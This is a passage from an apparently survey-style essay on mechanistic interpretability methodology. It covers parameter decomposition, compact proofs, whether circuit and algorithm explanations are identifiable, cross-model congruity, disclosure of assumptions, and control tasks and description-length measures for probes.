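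W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … ,

where each piece measures the activation along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. A separate trained function gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. The method then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays, while one with g = 0 may stay, shrink or disappear. Training keeps the output the same throughout and pushes the importances towards zero. This recovered the known mechanisms in the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones where APD struggled.

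### Ruling out a lookup table

Partial removal prevents a false explanation that closely resembles the unrestricted alignment map. Suppose a network has a single weight of 2 and sees only two inputs, A and B. Someone could split the weight into 2 + 2 − 2 and claim that the first part matters only for A, the second only for B, and the third for neither. If the test removes every unimportant part at once, the remaining weight is 2 for either input, and the explanation passes. But the split only assigns a separate part to each input and doesn't explain how the network works.

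*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trick for a whole training set, with one invented part per example. This produces a giant lookup table that can be built without looking inside the network. A stricter test requires the output to stay the same no matter which unimportant parts are left in. In the one-weight example, leaving B's part in place while processing A gives a weight of 4, so the false split fails this test.

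Random removal tests only a few of the possible combinations. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most, and trains the decomposition to withstand that removal. Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were ever used. On average, the model needed 205 pieces to process a token.

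Keeping only the important pieces raised the model's average prediction loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. The reconstruction therefore preserves much of the model's behaviour but misses a lot of what the model learned later.

The adversarial test is less favourable. Bushnaq and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes, to measure how far the output probabilities moved from the original. The divergence was 0.83 after a 20-step search for a damaging combination of unimportant pieces, and it rose to 3.84 with 80 steps and 40.2 with 320. So the claim that these pieces are unnecessary in any combination is false if taken literally.

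Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete robustness might rule out a useful description, because many tiny interactions that hardly ever matter could add up under a carefully chosen ablation. They suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations that researchers are likely to perform. This is reasonable for practical work, but unless researchers set a threshold in advance, it is unclear how bad a result would have to be to refute a decomposition.

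More encouragingly, when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of pieces allowed from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, transcoders, which are related to SAEs and learn to imitate a layer's computation, used more entries whenever their dictionaries grew. A stable number of pieces makes it less likely that the result depends on the researcher's choice of size, though it doesn't show that the pieces are the same each time.

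The pieces also give reason to doubt that attention heads are the right units for circuits. In the second attention layer, one pair of pieces caused several heads to attend to recent words. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced this attention, while removing other pieces of the same matrix had little effect. Treating each head as a unit would have split this mechanism across several heads.

### The assumptions that parameter decomposition makes

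Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition makes fewer assumptions about representations than SAEs or transcoders. SAEs and transcoders substitute a different kind of network, which can perform computations the original couldn't. VPD, a form of parameter decomposition, splits the original weights into pieces, so any combination of the pieces is a network with the same architecture.

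However, they assume that the network is modular and so uses different mechanisms on different inputs. A computation that used all the weights on every input would have no sparse decomposition. They also assume that mechanisms add together in the weights, and that their measures of simplicity favour real mechanisms over arbitrary pieces. The papers acknowledge that nobody has a principled measure of how simple a mechanism is. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes an alternative that decomposes gradients instead of weights, so researchers must also choose which quantity to reconstruct.

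Each piece in VPD reads one direction and writes one direction. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of such pieces, so writing it this way assumes nothing about how the network encodes features. Interpreting a single piece as a mechanism does assume that one piece is enough, and a mechanism that handles a circular feature would need at least two. Bushnaq and colleagues could group pieces into larger components but rarely did, because most individual pieces seemed interpretable.

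The method also contains a learned function that assigns importances, a transformer that reads activations from the whole model. Unlike an alignment map, it cannot supply later layers with a convenient activation, but it determines which pieces an explanation may ignore. The lookup table shows what it could do if the ablation test were weaker. Parameter decomposition has therefore moved much of the risk from translating features to assigning importance, where adversarial ablations can at least reveal some errors.

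Later work partly returns to using activations. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses information from activations to guide the decomposition. It studies models as large as Qwen-3-8B, but decomposes only one weight matrix in each. Some of its evaluations compare the pieces with features from a separately trained SAE, so those evaluations also depend on the assumptions behind SAEs.

Another way to avoid these choices is to train networks whose individual weights are easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies models in which most weights are zero. Researchers can examine the remaining weights directly, without wondering whether a decomposition reflects the model or the objective used to find it. However, they have to train a new network and can't use this approach to explain an existing dense one. The paper finds that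 individual weights in dense models are not interpretable in this way.

### Using an explanation to prove a bound

A compact proof tests whether an explanation can help guarantee a network's accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) developed the approach using small transformers that find the largest number in a list. Running a network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy, but this soon takes too much computation. Even lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs.

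*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers turn an explanation into a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. They must prove that the true accuracy is at least that high. A good explanation should make the bound tight (close to the true accuracy) and let the verifier compute it with much less work than running the network on every input.

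Suppose the explanation is that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. In a simplified version, each number gets a score, and its share of the attention is proportional to e raised to that score. The verifier compares the 2,016 pairs of different numbers and finds that the larger one always scores at least 5 higher. In a list of four different numbers, the largest therefore gets at least

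1 / (1 + 3e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.98

of the attention. The verifier also checks the weights that produce the output. Suppose it finds that full attention to the largest number would give the right answer a lead of at least 10, while full attention to any other number would put it at most 20 behind. The lead is then at least 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4, which proves that the network is right on every list of this kind without running any of them.

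Suppose someone claims that the network attends mostly to the first number in the list, wherever the largest one is. A verifier built on this claim must still use the actual weights. If the other three numbers are larger and score 5 higher, the first one's share of the attention could be as low as 1 / (1 + 3e⁵), or about 0.2 per cent. The verifier can then no longer guarantee any answer, so it proves only that accuracy is at least zero, which is true but useless.

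The false explanation fails here because the proof must assume the worst case wherever the explanation gives no correct information. A valid proof cannot compensate for a wrong explanation by changing how the network behaves, as an alignment map can. A verifier could check every input instead of using the explanation, but the amount of computation would reveal this.

A weak bound doesn't necessarily refute the explanation, which may still be right about the main mechanism. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies small errors without apparent structure as a major obstacle. For example, if 100 parts of a network each shift the lead by 0.1 in unrelated directions, the total shift will typically be about 1. But if a proof can't rule out that all the shifts point the same way, it must allow for a total of 10, which is more than the lead of 9.4. The paper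 suggests that future methods might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases.

A tight bound leaves some uncertainty too. It proves that the weights have the properties the proof relied on, such as the gap of 5 between attention scores, but not that a particular verbal description of those properties is the only good one. Another explanation might lead to an equally short proof of an equally tight bound. *Evaluating Explanations* says that Gross and colleagues, who introduced compact proofs, showed that faithful explanations lead to better proofs. The original paper more cautiously reports preliminary evidence that understanding a mechanism can shorten a proof, and that the tightness of the bound can be used to grade faithfulness.

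Compact proofs come closest to testing an explanation without assuming how features are encoded. A researcher may still guess that the network stores a number in a particular direction and organise the proof around that guess. If the guess is wrong, the proof becomes weaker or longer, but it cannot certify a higher accuracy than the network has.

So far, this has been practical only for very small networks. The 2024 experiments used transformers with one attention layer and no MLPs, trained on an artificial task. Even for these networks, the researchers could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about how attention heads turn the numbers they attend to into an output, and they learned nothing qualitatively new about the networks from the proofs.

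## How many explanations fit the same network

A compact proof can show that an explanation is good enough to guarantee a network's accuracy, but a different explanation might do equally well. The other methods covered so far don't rule this out either. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations and stated assumptions determine it uniquely.

Suppose two parcels with unknown weights a and b always sit on a scale together, and each reading is a + b plus a small random error. After thousands of readings, we know the total is 10 kilograms. But weights of 4 and 6 give the same distribution of readings as weights of 3 and 7, so we can't learn which pair is correct by taking more readings. Formally, a model with parameters θ is identifiable if P_θ ≠ P_θ′ whenever θ ≠ θ′, where P_θ is the distribution of observations the model predicts for θ. Here θ is the pair (a, b),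 and the model is not identifiable, although the total a + b is. To find the separate weights, we need either a new kind of observation, such as weighing one parcel alone, or an assumption, such as that the parcels weigh the same.

### An exhaustive search in small networks

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* applies this idea to mechanistic explanations. It calls an explanation identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same criteria. Two explanations are incompatible if they have the same purpose and use the same kind of simplification, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

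The researchers tested this on networks small enough to check the candidates exhaustively. Each network had two inputs and two hidden layers of two to five neurons, and it learned one or more logical functions such as XOR. The candidate explanations were combinations of logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. The researchers searched for them in the two ways that people usually do:

- **Circuit first.** They listed the subnetworks, deleted everything outside each one, and kept those that still computed the function without error. They then tried to label every neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, by drawing a line between activations that count as 0 and activations that count as 1. A set of labels passed if each neuron's value followed from the values of the neurons feeding into it.
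- **Algorithm first.** They listed formulas that compute the function, matched each formula's inner variables to groups of neurons in every possible way, and kept the matches with an IIA of 100 per cent.

The algorithm-first search used no rotation or learned map, so it relied on the privileged bases hypothesis, the most restrictive of the three assumptions about encoding. The table shows what passed in two networks that had learned XOR, each with three neurons per hidden layer.

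| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR by themselves | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Algorithms tested | 2 | 56 |
| Algorithms with perfect IIA | 2 | 4 |
| Locations where those algorithms fit | 159 | 12 |

Neither search produced a single answer at any stage. Interchange interventions narrowed the choice far more than the circuit criteria did, ruling out 52 of the 56 algorithms in the second network.

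### What the surviving explanations disagree about

Some of the surviving explanations differ very little. In the second network, two of the four successful formulas were "NOT (A AND B), AND (A OR B)" and "NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))". These use the same neurons for the same distinctions and only swap the labels 0 and 1. The other two formulas are also relabelled versions of each other, and they add a redundant check that at least one input is 1. The four algorithms therefore reduce to two, which differ only in that check. The ambiguity about location is more serious, because either of two first-layer neurons could stand for "A OR B".

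A circuit with 24 interpretations in the second network illustrates the two main sources of the huge numbers of circuit interpretations. One of its first-layer neurons passed as both NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only when both inputs are 0). The neuron had three activation levels, for zero, one and two inputs on, and its label depended on where the researchers drew the line between 0 and 1. Describing the neuron as counting the inputs that are on would have covered both labels, but the search allowed only two values per neuron.

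The other source is combinations of values that never occur. The first-layer values are P (a NAND) and Q (a NOR). If Q is 1, both inputs are 0, so P must also be 1, and P = 0 with Q = 1 is impossible on an ordinary run. One second-layer neuron met the labelling criterion both as "NOT P" and as "neither P nor Q", two gates that differ only on this combination. The criterion used only ordinary runs. An intervention could force the combination and might settle which label is right, but it would be testing a state that the network never reaches by itself.

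### Larger networks and more demanding tasks

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. The circuit medians are underestimates because the researchers skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one location for an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

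Other changes reduced some of these counts but did not solve the problem. Networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped being statistically significant after four functions. Training to a very low error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fit the network. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

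The researchers also trained a larger network, with two layers of 128 neurons, to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Attaching any of these to the unaltered first part gives a valid circuit for the whole network, which therefore has at least 3,209. But the part they searched was as small as the earlier networks, so the result is little evidence of what happens in large layers.

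Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a large language model, but there is reason to expect several explanations there too, since these models have many spare components, some of which take over when others fail. On the other hand, XOR has only four distinct inputs, so only 16 pairs of base and source inputs. A richer task gives a wrong explanation more chances to fail, and a language model performs many tasks with the same weights. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* concedes that the problem might disappear in large models but argues that anyone who thinks so should show why. The experiments do show that the usual criteria alone cannot guarantee a unique explanation.

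### Underspecification and overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit the same network. Underspecification means that the data are consistent with more than one explanation, as with the two gates that differ only on an impossible combination of inputs. Overdetermination means that several pathways in the network are each enough to produce the behaviour.

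The paper illustrates overdetermination with a network that takes an input X of 0 or 1. Two inner nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is Y = A OR B. To test a circuit, the researcher sets everything outside it to 0. The circuit containing only A gives Y = A = X, which is correct for both inputs. The circuit containing only B and the circuit containing both nodes are also correct. The two single-node circuits tie for smallest, and no rule that treats A and B alike can choose between them.

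A different test distinguishes between the circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1. The circuit with only B predicts 0 because it doesn't include A. Setting B to 1 refutes the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both nodes matches the network under both interventions. They are interchange interventions because each sets a node to the value it has when X = 1.

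Preferring simple explanations would have been harmful here because it would have excluded the only circuit that survives. The main remedy for overdetermination is to make more varied interventions, while the main remedy for underspecification is to permit fewer explanations, such as by limiting their complexity. For example, the unrestricted alignment map that Sutter and colleagues constructed already fits every permitted swap, so testing more such swaps can't refute the algorithm, but permitting only simpler maps might.

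Both remedies follow from the paper's general rule that adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that pass perfectly, and permitting more explanations can only enlarge it. In practice, the choice between them is less clear. If a neuron could stand for either "doctor" or "male" given the data, one sentence about a female doctor would help to settle its meaning. In a large network, redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them.

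### Why non-linear factors are not identifiable

Researchers in statistics and machine learning have worked for decades on a closely related problem, how to recover hidden factors z from observations h = g(z) when the function g is unknown. For example, the factors might be two voices, and the observations the mixtures recorded by two microphones. Independent component analysis assumes that the factors are statistically independent. If the mixing is linear and at most one factor has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, it can recover the factors, apart from their order and scale. Work on disentanglement has a similar aim, usually with neural networks and non-linear mixing.

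When the mixing is non-linear, independence is no longer enough to identify the original factors. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables, so they form a round cloud centred on the origin. Suppose we then rotate each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, say a quarter turn at distance 1 and a half turn at distance 2. Each ring maps onto itself, so the cloud keeps its distribution and the new coordinates are also independent and standard normal, but they mix the original factors. For example, (1, 0) and (2, 0) have the same z₂, but they move to (0, 1) and (−2, 0), which have different second coordinates.

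A researcher who sees only h cannot tell the original factors from the new ones, because a function that first undoes the rotation and then applies g produces the same observations. The argument also covers independent factors with other continuous distributions, since one can first stretch or squeeze each factor until it is normally distributed. As in the parcel example, more observations of the same kind don't help distinguish them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Locatello and colleagues (2019) and Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) for the general result, and applies it to methods that treat activations as generated by hidden concepts.

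This result concerns only observations, but researchers can also intervene on a neural network. Interventions help test competing explanations if they make the same physical change whatever the explanation, like setting A to 1 in the network with two pathways. Swapping a coordinate of an alignment map, however, makes a different physical change under each map, so a result obtained with one map doesn't refute an explanation that relies on another.

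### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

Researchers can make non-linear factors identifiable by recording something else with each observation, such as a label or the time. If the label changes the spread of z₁ but not of z₂, the cloud is no longer round for every label, so the rotation described above would be detectable. With enough variation of this kind, researchers can often recover the factors up to their order and a separate invertible change to each one. For example, they might recover temperature on an unfamiliar scale, but it wouldn't be mixed with pressure.

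Other results identify groups of coordinates, called blocks, but leave the coordinates within each block undetermined. This suits features such as the weekday circle, which needs two coordinates. One such result assumes that the observation is a sum of separate contributions, one from each block. Under that assumption, a researcher can identify the plane that contains the circle, but not the axes within that plane.

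Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* whether this remaining freedom can damage a causal explanation. They start with an exact constructive abstraction, in which each of the algorithm's variables has its own block, and consider every invertible way to rewrite the coordinates. They prove that a rewriting preserves every such abstraction if and only if it changes coordinates separately within each block and then possibly rearranges the coordinates. The researcher has to track where each block's coordinates go and intervene on whole blocks.

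Mixing two blocks can break an abstraction even if it loses no information. Suppose two binary variables, x₁ and x₂, each have their own block, and we rewrite them as y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂. The original variables are still recoverable, because x₁ = y₁ XOR y₂. But setting x₁ to 0 now means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁, so the value written to y₁ depends on the input. The variable x₁ no longer has its own block, and setting y₁ to a constant does not set x₁ to a constant.

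The theorem also helps explain how contradictory algorithms could fit the same XOR network under unrestricted maps. Both maps gave the four ordinary activations the coordinates (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), but they turned the mixture (4, 3) into different activations. Any change within each coordinate that keeps the four ordinary points fixed would also keep (4, 3) fixed. The two maps therefore differ by more than a change within blocks, and a method that identified the blocks would distinguish them.

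However, Zaghw and colleagues assume that the right blocks and a correct abstraction are already available. A change outside their class must break at least one abstraction, but it may leave a particular one intact. Their experiment was also small and artificial. They trained 11 autoencoders whose structure matched the process that generated the data, and kept the five that reconstructed it well. After fitting maps between corresponding blocks, they could transfer an edit from one autoencoder to the other four with a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.007 in the original. This shows that edits to blocks can carry over between separately trained models, but not how to find blocks in a language model.

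### Discovering an algorithm through anchors

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to find the algorithm without starting from a proposed one. They assume that low-level variables, such as neurons, influence one another only through a smaller number of hidden factors. They also assume that every factor has "anchors", meaning at least one variable that influences only that factor and at least one that depends only on that factor. The anchors don't have to be known in advance.

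A small table of connections shows how anchors help. Suppose neurons 1, 2 and 3 influence neurons 5, 6 and 7 through two factors:

| | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Neuron 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Neuron 3 | yes | yes | yes |

Neither neuron 1's nor neuron 2's set of connections contains a smaller neuron's set. If every factor has anchors, a neuron with such a minimal set must feed only one factor. One factor therefore influences neurons 5 and 6, the other influences 6 and 7, and neuron 3 feeds both factors. Saulus and colleagues prove that, given the anchors, the division into factors is unique except for their order. Without such an assumption, one could split a factor in two without changing any observed variable.

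The connections still don't determine the factors' values. Any invertible relabelling of a factor works equally well if the later steps undo it. If each factor is a linear function of the variables that feed it, the only relabellings left are changes of scale and zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

In simulations that met the assumptions, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when the relationships from variables to factors, from factors to variables, or both were linear. When both were non-linear, the average fell to 0.63. This fall is consistent with the theory, since ordinary correlation isn't designed to detect a match after an arbitrary relabelling. But the learned factors were imperfect even in the easier cases, so proving that the right answer is unique doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

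Assuming that anchors exist is also an assumption about encoding. If a network spreads every factor over all its neurons, as a rotated code does, there may be no neuron that belongs to just one factor. Saulus and colleagues think it plausible that some neurons in a large network contribute to a single concept, and their condition is weaker than requiring every neuron to do so. But the condition still relies partly on individual neurons being meaningful units, so this route to uniqueness depends on a mild form of the privileged bases hypothesis.

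### Whether uniqueness matters

One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network. There is a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics start from different quantities but make the same predictions.

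This reply works well for explanations at different levels of detail. For example, a network that implements the hierarchical equality algorithm with both equalities also implements the version with only the left equality, which describes the same computation in less detail. Someone who learns that both are correct has no reason to reject either.

The pragmatic view can't dismiss contradictory explanations, because relying on a wrong one can leave a researcher unable to control the network's behaviour. In the network with two pathways, "A is the mechanism" and "B is the mechanism" contradict each other, and both are false because either pathway is enough to produce the behaviour. A researcher who wants to remove the behaviour and believes that A is the mechanism will disable A and find that nothing changes.

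The pragmatic reply is stronger when two explanations agree about every intervention that anyone plans to make. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can differ arbitrarily on new data. It adds that researchers who believe a network runs one particular algorithm also need identifiability, because without it their evidence can't single out that algorithm.

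### When two interpretations are the same

To count contradictory explanations, researchers need to know when two descriptions give the same explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. This definition correctly treats the relabelled XOR formulas as equivalent. It also separates the copying and conjunction algorithms if the permitted maps are narrow enough that some network fits one algorithm but not the other.

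The principle would fail if any invertible map were permitted. Under Sutter and colleagues' assumptions, every network that solves a task fits every algorithm for that task, so all those algorithms would count as equivalent. Sun and Toneva likewise tie their notion to a chosen level of abstraction, because they find that a version without one gives pathological results.

Their practical test compares two models without describing either model's algorithm. It makes variants of each model by changing components outside the model's circuit for the task, which shouldn't affect its algorithm. It then checks whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, allowing for linear transformations. If the models share an algorithm, the other model should be closer about half the time. The score, called congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if a model's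 own variant is always closer.

To calibrate the score, the researchers hand-coded six ways of checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. They generated 100 different transformers for each method. Models that used the same method had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting methods, but 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. The score therefore reflected broad similarities as well as exact matches.

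They also applied it to indirect object identification, for which earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit and Pythia models share another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier findings, although Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M each had unexpectedly high congruity with one of the GPT-2 models.

If the method is reliable, a researcher could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But the method requires a circuit for each model, and a model may have many valid circuits. It also measures similarity only up to linear transformations, so two models that run the same algorithm could look unrelated if their encodings differ nonlinearly. High congruity also doesn't show that a description of the shared algorithm is correct.

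### Disclosing identification assumptions

Since uniqueness always depends on assumptions, readers need to know which ones a study makes. Lin and Liu checked whether ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing disclose their assumptions. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness or alignment accuracy as support for a causal claim without stating what else would have to be true, and three did so in part. The other two clearly distinguished the score from the causal claim, and both were critiques of existing methods.

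The ten papers were not a random sample, and one person coded them, so the figures can't show how common the problem is. Some of the coding is also debatable. For example, the audit lists the GPT-2 circuit paper by Wang and colleagues as having no falsifiability test, even though the circuit failed the hardest version of the paper's own completeness test.

In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section on identification assumptions. But they saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area, and an abstract wouldn't normally contain such a section. They agreed on what kind of causal claim the abstract made for 80 per cent of the papers, but on whether it disclosed assumptions for only 57 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56 for the type of claim and 0.26 for disclosure.

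Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement strengthens their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to code. Unclear assumptions could explain the low agreement, but so could vague coding rules or the lack of full texts. The second audit is therefore weak evidence about what the papers disclose. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on it, since a reader can't judge a causal claim without knowing its assumptions.

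Their proposal borrows a convention from econometrics, where researchers are expected to say why their data support a causal conclusion. A paper on mechanistic interpretability would do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether its claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions behind that strategy.
4. Test at least one of the main assumptions.
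5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

An activation patching study would list among its assumptions that the patched components account for all the causal pathways, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the chosen score measures the property in question. A DAS study would also have to assume that its search found a real match rather than a statistical accident. It should state which family of maps it used, since a different family could change the conclusion.

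Disclosure lets other researchers see which assumption to challenge, though it doesn't make an explanation unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that when several explanations fit the evidence, researchers should report all of them, not just the one their method returned. If researchers had tested the network with two pathways only by removing nodes outside each circuit, the right conclusion would be that either pathway is enough and that the test can't establish anything more.

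## Controls that separate the map's work from the network's

A score such as IIA depends on both the network and the map fitted to it. To estimate how much of the score comes from the map, researchers can repeat the analysis where they know the claimed mechanism is missing, then compare the two scores. They have developed several such controls for probes. If a probe labels words as nouns, verbs and so on with 97 per cent accuracy, the network may encode parts of speech, or the probe may have learned them from its own training data.

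### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label and used the same label in every context, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A language model has no reason to encode such labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They then defined

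selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real labels right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real labels but much better at memorising the random ones. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 neurons raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real labels only slightly, to 97.2 per cent.

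Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6 per cent) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses their identity as a shortcut.

If they are right, control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe, because the probe must identify the word before it can recall the random label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a new kind of probe that had looked highly selective in another test. The probe got 74.48 per cent of the random labels right, which would have made it the least selective of those compared. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. Barez and colleagues still present high selectivity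 as a sign that a network encodes the property being probed.

Measuring selectivity also doesn't settle how much accuracy to give up for it. When Hewitt and Liang's probes had to predict which words are grammatically linked, the most accurate of the tuned probes was non-linear, but the most selective was not. A researcher who chose the most selective probe could miss information that the network stores non-linearly.

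Later studies use controls that test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control.

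### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block without any help. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and they repeat this with more and more data. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

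L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next one.

Suppose there are eight labels of two kinds. The first two take one bit each to encode. If a probe trained on those two gives each of the other six a probability of 0.9, they take about 0.15 bits each, for a total of 2.9 bits. If the probe has learned nothing and gives each a probability of 0.5, the total is 8 bits.

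On ELMo's first layer, the real part-of-speech labels took 96 kilobits to encode and the random ones took 515, although the probe's accuracy was over 90 per cent for both. On the input layer, accuracy was misleadingly higher for the random labels (96.3 per cent) than for the real ones (93.7 per cent), but the real labels still had the shorter code, at 173 kilobits compared with 302. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, but the real labels had the shorter code in all ten.

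Their second version directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior, a probability distribution over weights, and the number of bits is the divergence between this prior and the distribution that training produces. The results of the two versions mostly agreed, including when Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy whose upper layers had random weights. The trained model generally gave shorter codes, but for deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the random model's top layer had the shorter code under the second version, at 54.3 kilobits against 56.8 for the trained model.

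The prior is also the method's weak point. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that a researcher can always choose a prior that makes a favoured probe look simple. The first version needs no prior over weights, but Alice and Bob must still agree on the kind of probe and how to train it.

### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should report a probe's accuracy and complexity together, because either one alone leads to absurd results. If only accuracy matters, a powerful enough probe can recover from the activations almost anything that the original sentence determines. The best representation by simplicity alone is a list with one entry per word, all zero except the entry for the word that is present. Simple probes did better on such lists, and on random vectors, than on activations from BERT.

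Their procedure is to train many probes of differing complexity. For linear probes, they minimise

−Σ log p(correct label) + λ‖W‖,

where ‖W‖ measures the size of the probe's weight matrix and a larger λ forces the probe to be simpler. They then keep each probe that has no rival both simpler and more accurate. These probes form the Pareto frontier, and the area under it, called the hypervolume, sums up the representation in one number.

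Suppose probe complexity runs from 0 to 10. Probes on representation A reach an accuracy of 0.6 at complexity 2 and 0.9 at complexity 6, so the area under the accuracy curve is 4 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.9 = 6.0. Probes on representation B reach 0.8 at complexity 1 and never improve, so the area is 9 × 0.8 = 7.2, and B scores higher. If complexity may go up to 30, the areas become 24.0 and 23.2, and A scores higher. The area needs an upper limit on complexity to be finite, and in this example the limit determines which representation scores higher. Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting the area without the curve.

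Even the full curves gave the strange result that, on simple tasks, fastText vectors, which ignore a word's context, seemed to encode more grammar than BERT's activations. Pimentel and colleagues blamed the tasks, since knowing the word is often enough to label its part of speech. When they asked for a complete grammatical analysis of each sentence, the representations that use context did much better.

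None of these methods settled how powerful a probe should be. They measure the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, but researchers still have to decide how much complexity to accept, and that depends on how non-linear they expect the network's encoding to be.

### From probes to alignment maps

Control tasks carry over most directly. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) applied one to DAS. The paper used 29 tasks, mostly about grammar, such as making a model continue "The author near the senators" with "are" by patching in an activation from "The authors near the senators". Each patch changed the activation along a single direction, and the paper compared seven ways of choosing that direction, including DAS and the weights of a linear probe.

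Arora and colleagues measured how much a patch raised the odds of the source's word over the base's, on a logarithmic scale where zero means no effect. In the Pythia model with one billion parameters, DAS averaged 10.74 and the linear probe 3.66. However, DAS can make a model produce an arbitrary mapping from inputs to outputs. After adjusting for each method's success at this, they got 3.34 for DAS and 4.24 for the probe. The probe's adjusted score was also higher in the other five models with at least 160 million parameters, while DAS scored slightly higher in the three smaller ones. Much of DAS's advantage in the larger models therefore came from its ability to fit whatever targets it was given.

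The nine false carry matches that Sutter and colleagues built in Llama-3.1-8B also serve as a control task. Each was at least 96.6 per cent accurate, so even a perfect score for the sensible change of 10 would have been at most 3.4 points higher.

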